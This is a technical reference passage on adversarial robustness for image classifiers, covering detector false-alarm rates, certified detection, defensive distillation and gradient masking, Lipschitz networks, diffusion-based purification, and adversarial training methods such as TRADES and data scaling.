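Researchers usually test detectors on roughly equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary images, but attacks may be very rare in service. Suppose 100 of every million inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. For every million inputs, it raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones (5% of the 999,900 ordinary inputs), so only about one alarm in 527 is real.

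If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

On a balanced test, where half the inputs are adversarial (p = 0.5), the same detector looks excellent because 95% of its alarms are real. In the next table, the detection rate stays at 95% and attacks stay at 100 per million inputs.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
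|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

In practice, a stricter threshold would also lower the detection rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. That makes detectors easier to compare, but when attacks are rare, even 1% may be far too high.

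Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per alarm, the alarms in the 5% example take about 417 hours to review, and someone who finds one real attack in every 527 cases will probably stop looking carefully. If a car's camera system classifies ten images a second, a rate of 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the car cannot stop for each one. Waiting for several alarms in a row would filter out independent false alarms, but an odd-looking sign is likely to trigger the detector in successive frames.

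An online service can detect an attacker more easily, because the attacker may need many attempts. If false alarms are independent and occur on 5% of inputs, about one honest client in 90 million would raise 10 alarms in 20 inputs by chance. A client with an unusual camera could still produce a long run of false alarms, so the operator should investigate before blocking anyone.

### Recent detectors and certified detection

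Newer detectors use more elaborate signals. ContraNet generates an image from the class the network predicted and compares it with the input. A²D measures how much more an image must be altered before its label changes, because adversarial images tend to lie close to a decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues tested A²D on ImageNet against a standard many-step attack, and it caught about 90% of adversarial images with 11.2% false alarms. They warn that an attacker who knows about such a detector may be able to evade it.

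Their own detector, from October 2026, comes with a proof for some networks. It relies on the margin q(x), which is the gap between the network's highest score for x and its second-highest. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the scores can change: moving the input by a distance ε changes the scores by at most L × ε. A successful attack must first wipe out the original label's lead and then build a lead for the wrong label. For the ℓ2 norm, the limit on the scores implies

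q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

The detector has no access to the original image x, but q(x) cannot be negative. Every successful attack within the budget must therefore have a margin of at most √2 · L · ε, and the detector flags all inputs with margins up to that value. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. The proof covers every attack within the budget, however the attacker designs it, but the detector also flags ordinary images with small margins.

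The proof needs a known value of L. Some networks, such as SortNet, guarantee L = 1 by design. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value by attacking each incoming image and measuring how quickly the margin shrinks. The table gives false-alarm rates for the full proof on SortNet and for the better of their two detectors that estimate L on three other networks. The detection rate was at least 99% in every case.

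| Network and images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, CIFAR-10 (full proof) | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | 7.6% | 20.0% | 32.2% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 3.6% | 8.2% | 15.4% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the fully certified detector rejects more than half of all ordinary images, and the detector on the ordinary network rejects nearly all of them. The ImageNet results look better partly because the attacker is weaker. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread over 224 by 224 pixels averages only a third of an intensity level per colour value. With an ℓ∞ budget of just 2/255, the detector on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a false-alarm rate of 90.5%.

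Zhang and colleagues compare their detection rule for SortNet with a simpler one, which flags any input whose label SortNet cannot guarantee within the perturbation budget. They report 86% false alarms for the simpler rule at ε = 0.5. But by their formulas, the two rules should flag the same inputs. The difference in results probably comes from different constants in the calculations, so it is weak evidence that their rule is better.

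The guarantee is also much weaker when the detector has to estimate L, because it then covers an attack only if the estimate is high enough. Researchers can check this in a laboratory, where they have the original image, but an operator cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a particular live input. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, the guarantee covered 75% of standard attacks.

Zhang and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that maximized the wrong label's margin. The detector still flagged every successful attack on CIFAR-10, but the share under guarantee fell to 8.5%. A more thorough estimate of L raised that share to 77.5%. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of attempts produced a wrong answer that escaped detection. These are good results against an informed attacker, but the attack targeted only the margin and did not try to lower the estimate of L, which sets the threshold.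 The first failed attack on dropout uncertainty is a reason to try an attack on the estimate before relying on these figures.

Speed is also an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that the two estimating detectors took an average of 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet picture on their graphics processor. They estimated that a self-driving car's vision system has tens of milliseconds available.

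## Mitigation by changing the network or cleaning its input

Mitigation methods are meant to produce the correct answer even when the input has been altered. A detector can at best reject such an input, which is little help to a car that must decide immediately whether it is approaching a stop sign. Some mitigation methods change the network or how it learns, and others clean the input before the network classifies it.

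### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a small one on its output probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same design. Their method alters the softmax, the function that converts a network's scores z into probabilities p, by adding a temperature T:

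pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

An ordinary network uses T = 1. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are then 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 20 they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so a high temperature makes the network look much less certain without changing which class comes first. The defence works in four steps, two of which train a network:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels.
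2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to stop the network from becoming overconfident about ambiguous images. They also noted that the gradient of each probability contains the factor 1/T, so for fixed scores, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They argued that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but conceded that this step needed further formal analysis.

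The attack used to test the defence uses gradients to pick a few input values, up to 112 per image, and changes each by a large amount. The table shows how often the attack produced the wrong label the attacker wanted, in 900 attempts per network.

| Images | No distillation | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.89% | 91% | 24.67% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 92.78% | 67% | 5.11% |

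Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The defence adds no computation at run time, because the finished network is the same size as an ordinary one. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

Distillation at T = 1 barely helped on digits, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. These results were an early sign of a problem with the defence, because they meant that nearly all of its apparent benefit came from raising the temperature.

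### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that training at T = 100 makes the network learn to produce scores about 100 times larger, because every score is divided by 100 before the softmax. The average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in a distilled one. When the operator sets the temperature back to 1, these larger scores enter the softmax without being scaled down.

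Suppose "cat" scores 2 higher than "dog" in an ordinary network and 200 higher in a distilled one. In the distilled network, the softmax then gives "dog" a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. Papernot and colleagues had themselves found that, at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They interpreted this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive.

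An attacker can restore the gradients by dividing the scores by 100 again. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the network in use. With this correction and two smaller changes, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits and changed an average of 36 pixels, less than 5% of the image. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner admit that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

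The later attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which work on the raw scores, succeeded every time against distillation. The paper reports that distillation raised the average ℓ2 change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60 for a randomly chosen wrong label, but for the easiest wrong label the average was only 0.36, within the usual budget of 0.5. Attacks made on an undefended network also worked on the distilled one. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that even a much simpler gradient-sign attack gets past the defence.

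Distillation is the standard example of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. If the gradients are zero on most images, or if an attack fails on the probabilities but succeeds on the raw scores, the defence has only disabled one way of searching for adversarial examples.

### The revised version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted the criticism and removed the high temperature. In the new version, 20 passes with dropout measure the first network's uncertainty about each training image, much as in Feinman and colleagues' detector. The second network has an additional "outlier" class, and its training labels divide the probability between the correct class and this new one:

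- outlier class: α · σ(x) / σ_max
- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x) / σ_max

Here σ(x) is the uncertainty on the image, σ_max is the highest uncertainty on any training image, and α sets the weight given to uncertainty. With α = 0.9, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its correct class. An extra training term is meant to help against very small changes.

The resulting network is partly a detector, since it can either recover the correct label or flag the input as an outlier. It runs as fast as an ordinary network because the repeated passes happen only during training. On digits, clean accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network flagged fewer than 1% of unaltered images as outliers. It correctly handled a large share of the attacks from two older methods when the ℓ2 change was below 4. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack still succeeded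 at some settings.

The best argument for the revision is that attacks built on a separate network worked about as well against the defended network as attacks built on it directly. If the defence had been masking gradients, the attacks from the separate network should have worked clearly better. But Papernot and McDaniel tested only handwritten digits and called their evaluation preliminary. Success on digits is weak evidence that a defence will work on other images, since the detectors that worked on digits failed on CIFAR-10.

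### Seven of nine defences

Gradient masking turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, all with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' threat models.

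The next table covers four of the six, as tested without adversarial training.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy originally reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as compression or rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% for the best | 0% |
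| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: moves the picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The partial exception was Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

Some of these defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as compressing the picture. Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get past such steps. The attacker runs the whole defence forwards but replaces that step with a simple substitute when calculating the gradient. Because compression returns a picture much like the one it received, the substitute can return its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many iterations of the attack.

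Other defences make random changes, so a gradient calculated for one random choice may not suit the next. To get around this, the attacker averages the gradient over several choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The inventors of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran one, and it fooled the classifier even when they required each attack to work ten times out of ten.

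PixelDefend and Defense-GAN hinder gradient-based attacks because their long chains of calculations make the gradient vanish or explode. BPDA worked against PixelDefend and partly against Defense-GAN.

Adding a masking defence to a good defence can also weaken it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under the new attack, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The two defences in the study that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

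Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the attacker's success.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign before anyone broke it. Examples made on another network cut its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% for examples made with full access. However, the absence of all five signs proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had said the same when they published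 the list.

### Limiting how far the scores can move

A more principled approach is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly as its input changes. Such a network has a small Lipschitz constant L, the same limit the certified detector relies on. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. The network therefore cannot enlarge a change if none of its layers can, whereas ten layers that can each double a change might together magnify it 1,024 times.

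*Parseval Networks* (2017), by Cisse and colleagues, applies this idea layer by layer. Training keeps the rows of each weight matrix W close to length 1 and at right angles to one another, and a matrix with such rows cannot lengthen any input. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) gives the correction that follows each training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

For a single weight and β = 0.1, this moves 1.2 down to 1.15 and 0.8 up to 0.83, both closer to 1. Where two branches meet, a Parseval network takes a weighted average of their outputs, because adding them, as ordinary networks do, could double a change.

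All this work happens during training, so it adds no computation at run time. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Parseval networks as competitive in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more robust than their ordinary counterparts. Being more robust than an ordinary network is easy, since ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets.

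Anyone can check the constraint on the finished network without running an attack. But it holds only approximately, and the last layer has just the usual penalty on large weights, so an assessor should calculate the actual bound. This bound tends to be too pessimistic because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, and there may be no single input change that triggers them all.

The bound also depends on the norm. Cisse and colleagues limited the ℓ2 size of changes. An ℓ∞ attack that alters every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so even with L = 1 the scores may change by up to 1.74.

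Robustness depends on the top class's lead relative to L, so a small L is not enough by itself. If a developer divides all the scores by 100, L and the lead both become 100 times smaller, and the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Distillation did the reverse, multiplying both leads and sensitivity. For the ℓ2 norm, the label is safe if the lead exceeds the certified detector's threshold, √2 · L · ε. By this test, SortNet's lead was too small on more than half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.5. A Lipschitz defence has failed in this way when the developer can show a low constant but not large enough leads.

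Deep contractive networks use a gentler version of the same idea. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added a penalty to the loss for each layer:

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ / ∂hⱼ₋₁‖₂.

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, the fraction measures how strongly that output changes with the output of the previous layer, and λⱼ sets the weight of the penalty. The loss trains the network to keep useful information, while the penalty trains it to ignore the rest. Gu and Rigazio report no significant drop in performance, and the trained network runs at normal speed.

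Unlike a Lipschitz bound, the penalty applies only at the training images. Papernot and colleagues criticised a similar penalty because it constrains the network only very near those images, so a somewhat larger change can escape it. Consistent with this objection, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that an optimisation attack still found adversarial examples for contractive networks, although it needed larger changes on average. The defence fails if those larger changes are still within the budget, and the average increase alone does not show whether they are.

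### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

Gu and Rigazio also trained a second network to remove adversarial changes from the picture before it reached the classifier, and it removed a substantial amount of them. But when they attacked the two networks together, they needed even smaller changes to fool the pair than to fool the classifier alone. Later methods for cleaning the input have also had to be tested against attacks on the whole system.

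Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Add random noise to the received picture, up to a chosen level.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, each of which makes the picture more like those it was trained on.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

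Adding noise to a picture and then removing it with a diffusion model might erase an attack for two reasons. The noise can mask the attacker's change, and the model rebuilds the picture from what real pictures look like, so an artificial pattern is unlikely to survive. Nie and colleagues, who introduced a diffusion purifier called DiffPure in 2022, proved that clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as the noise increases.

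The noise has to be strong, however, because the attacker's small changes add up. In an attack of 8/255, the changes to 3,072 colour values have a combined length of 1.74. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each colour value is eight times the largest single change, but it typically moves the picture by only 0.25 in the direction of the attack. More noise would hide the attack better, but it would also remove more of the details that identify the object, so cleaning a noisy picture of a cat may produce a picture of a dog.

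An operator can place purification in front of an existing classifier without retraining it, and unlike most adversarial training, purification does not depend on one norm. Its main drawback is the time it takes, because the diffusion model has to run for every input.

The long calculation also made early tests unreliable. Exact gradients through hundreds of steps need a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used an approximation called the adjoint method. Lee and Kim later showed that this method can overstate robust accuracy. They proposed a better approximation that runs the cleaning process in fewer, longer steps. Athalye and colleagues had earlier pointed out that making an attack take longer does not in itself make a defence more robust.

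The table shows how much the choice of attack matters. All three systems use the same classifier design on CIFAR-10, and the attacker's perturbation budget is 8/255. EOT means the attacker averaged gradients over the purifier's random choices.

| System | Unaltered | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 81.45% | 63.06% | 46.84% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 85.24% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
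| An adversarially trained network | 87.51% | not given | 63.38% | 66.01% |

DiffPure loses about 35 percentage points between the weakest attack and the strongest. Only the lowest figure in each row is useful to an assessor, because the attacker can choose which attack to use.

### Noise amplification

NADD, published in January 2026, adds much more noise than earlier purifiers. To avoid losing the object in the picture, each cleaning step also pulls the picture towards a copy of the input with a small random change. This pull has to stop before cleaning ends. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model rebuilt the adversarial changes along with the picture. Stopping the pull too early lowers clean accuracy.

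On ImageNet, NADD set a record under AutoAttack, with 44.23% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.23% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 39.11% and 63.86%, respectively. For an operator who expects few adversarial inputs, the 12-point gain in clean accuracy may matter more than the gain in robust accuracy.

NADD's record is less secure, because its lead over the previous best purifier is about two percentage points, or roughly 11 of the 512 test images. The 44.23% may also be too high, since on CIFAR-10 NADD scored nearly 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with EOT. Nguyen and colleagues correctly say that NADD beats adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but it loses, 59.52% to 63.38%, when each method's lowest score is compared.

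NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for the previous best method. That would be fast enough for a service that checks uploaded photographs, but it is far too slow for a self-driving car.

### One attack against many purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported a weakness that tests of single purifiers cannot reveal. They built attacks through DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier that cleans a picture in three steps. They then tried the same altered pictures on eight other purifiers, without access to those purifiers' gradients or answers. The pictures were ImageNet-style photographs, altered within a perturbation budget of 4/255.

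| Purifier | Wrong answers, attack made on the classifier alone | Wrong answers, attack made through DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and blurring | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

DiffPure has an error rate of 6.0% when the attacker ignores the purifier, close to its 4.8% on unaltered pictures. It fails on nearly two-thirds of pictures when the attacker has practised on a different purifier. The team highlights an average attack success rate of 80.4%, but this includes a classifier with no purifier. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone and 72.6% for the five that use diffusion (the last five in the table).

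Wang and colleagues attribute this to shared weak spots. They mapped which parts of a picture still affect each purifier's output after small random changes, and the maps for every pair overlapped. But an attack's success also depends on the practice purifier. Attacks made through the averaging filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, probably because they relied on changes that a stronger purifier removes.

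The same tests help to explain why the 81.45% in the earlier table overstates DiffPure's robustness. BPDA treats the purifier as if it left the picture unchanged. This is nearly true of compression, but diffusion visibly redraws even clean pictures. With DDIM as the practice purifier, BPDA fooled DiffPure only 15.8% of the time.

The figures for DiffPure also suggest that AutoAttack underestimates the danger to diffusion purifiers, and NADD's ImageNet record depends on AutoAttack. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, AutoAttack cut DiffPure's ImageNet accuracy from 71.48% to 38.71% at the same budget, overturning about 46% of its correct answers. An attack made without access to DiffPure should succeed less often than that, but it succeeded 63.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different test pictures.

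Wang and colleagues did not test NADD. Its heavier noise might remove changes that survive DiffPure, but NADD also deliberately pulls the picture back towards the one the attacker supplied. All the systems in their experiment used the same ordinary classifier, which the attacker also had. The result therefore applies most directly to an operator who puts a purifier in front of a publicly available network. A private classifier might lower the attack's success rate.

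Keeping the purifier secret, or switching between purifiers at random, therefore gives little protection if the alternatives share the same weaknesses. Before relying on NADD, an assessor should ask for results from attacks through both DDIM and NADD. The DDIM attack took about 2.3 minutes per picture, so 500 pictures would need roughly 19 hours of computing.

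## Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters images to fool the network while it is still learning, and trains it to label them correctly. The trained network needs no detector or purifier and runs as fast as any other network of its size. Adversarial training has so far held up better than other defences, including against the attacks of Athalye and colleagues.

### The min-max objective

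Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The attacker looks for the change that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), and the developer trains the network to make that worst-case loss as small as possible (the outer minimum). Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. If a developer could bring the worst-case loss close to zero on every image, no allowed change would fool the network.

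In practice, the training program repeats these steps, here for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack the batch. With the weights held fixed, move each image to a random point within the budget, then take seven or ten PGD steps that raise its loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Calculate how this loss changes with each weight, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
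5. Discard the altered images and attack the next batch afresh, because the network has changed.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

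### What the training does to the weights

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin m be y times the classifier's score, so that m is positive when the answer is right. The usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An attacker who can change every input value by ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

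log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

For the linear classifier used earlier, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can cut an image's margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.96. If the margin was 1.0, it falls to 0.04, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.67. Giving both classes equal probability would produce a loss of 0.69.

The formula also shows which weights remain after adversarial training. Suppose the weight on input value xᵢ is positive, and xᵢ is measured from its average, so it can be negative. Raising the weight by a small amount adds y·xᵢ times that amount to the ordinary margin, but also lets the attacker subtract a further ε times that amount. Training on this image therefore raises the weight only if y·xᵢ is greater than ε. If y·xᵢ is typically 0.02, the input value helps an ordinary classifier, but adversarial training with ε = 0.031 pushes its weight towards zero. Such an input is a non-robust feature in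 the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. A linear classifier that stops using many of these features has less evidence about the label, which is one way robustness can reduce clean accuracy.

### The survey's two papers

Of the two papers that Zhang and Li put in this group, only one trains on adversarial examples.

In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) wrote down the min-max objective two years before Mądry and colleagues. They approximated the inner maximum with one gradient step, which is the same as FGSM for the ℓ∞ norm, and expected training to take about twice as long as usual. They trained only on altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used a mixture of original and altered ones.

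To test the method on CIFAR-10, Shaham and colleagues collected 1,712 adversarial images that an ordinary network always misclassified. After retraining with ℓ∞ perturbations, the network classified 65.01% of them correctly, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 90.79% to 91.36%. But the attack that produced these adversarial images targeted the original network. Their direct attacks on the retrained network used only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

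Mądry and colleagues later showed that a network could pass such a test without being robust. At larger perturbation budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow range of changes FGSM produces, but it was not robust to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. At small budgets, the two attacks find similar examples, so training with FGSM can be adequate. Developers who train with a one-step attack to save time therefore need to test the finished network with a many-step attack.

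Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, the group's other paper, used no attack at all. They added random Gaussian noise to each image x to make a copy x′, and minimised

loss on x + α · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where D measures how far apart the network's two outputs are and α sets the weight of this term. The aim was to keep the output stable when someone compresses, shrinks or crops a picture. They compared outputs because training on noisy copies as ordinary examples did not work well. In an image-ranking task, even moderate noise reduced the score from 7,312 to 6,300.

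As intended, stability training raised accuracy on heavily compressed ImageNet pictures from 61.1% to 67.9%, with no loss on the originals. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared it with adding distorted pictures to the training set. Stability training did as well or better on specific distortions, and it helped more consistently with distortions not used in training.

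This method gives almost no protection against an attacker. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. Its accuracy fell from 94.64% to 0.15% under a PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255. An assessor who relied on the survey's label would wrongly expect the method to protect against such attacks.

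### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and their co-authors kept the shape of the stability loss and replaced the random noise with an attack. Their method, TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where x′ may be any image within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the network if its answer can change anywhere nearby, and β sets the balance between them. At x′ = x, the second term has no slope for an attack to follow, so the attack starts from a copy with a tiny amount of random noise.

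The two terms correspond to clean error and boundary error, which add up to robust error (one minus robust accuracy). Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed change could push across a class boundary. The ten-image example near the start of this reference had a clean error of 10% and a true robust error of 60%, so its boundary error was 50%.

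The next table shows the effect of β on a fairly small CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy less, per point gained, than later ones. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 raises robust accuracy by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4, while going from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by one point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1.

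On a larger network with β = 1, TRADES also improved on the earlier method in both clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's network under the same attack. With β = 6, robust accuracy rose to 56.61% and clean accuracy fell to 84.92%.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks overfit surprisingly little, even when trained for a very long time. Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks do overfit. After a certain point in training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises.

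The remedy is to use a copy of the network saved earlier in training. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, this reduced the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%. It also made Mądry's original method perform as well as the best methods of the time. Some of the progress reported after 2017 may therefore have come from stopping training at a better point, and new training methods should be compared with a baseline that was also stopped early.

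Early stopping requires a set of images for choosing which saved copy of the network to keep. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a common routine in which the developer holds back 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every pass through the data, and keeps the copy with the highest robust accuracy. An assessor should check that the developer did not use the test images to choose the copy, because that would inflate the reported robust accuracy.

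### Synthetic images

More data is the other remedy for overfitting. The second term of TRADES does not use the label, so it works on unlabelled pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which an ordinary network labels the extra pictures so that both terms can use them.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and developers now add tens of millions more from a diffusion model. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data for a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD at 8/255.

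| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Adding generated images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. This strongly supports the view that robust networks lack training data, but vision transformers are known to need a lot of data, so other designs may gain less. Because they had so many images, Wu and colleagues skipped early stopping and used the final network.

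Surprisingly, the network in the last row did almost as well as the best one, even though it was trained without any real photographs. However, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues generated training sets at seven levels of quality and found that poorer images limited a network's performance, no matter how many there were.

### Model size and compute

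Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained on PGD adversarial examples of handwritten digits gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the digits well from ordinary examples. The network needs the extra size because a boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images.

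Bartoldson and colleagues turned the choice of size into a calculation. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E depend on image quality. The fit implies that the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a developer should use a network about 3 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images.

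By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point higher. Smaller networks also run faster once deployed. According to the fit, a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more computing for training. The largest network in the study was trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

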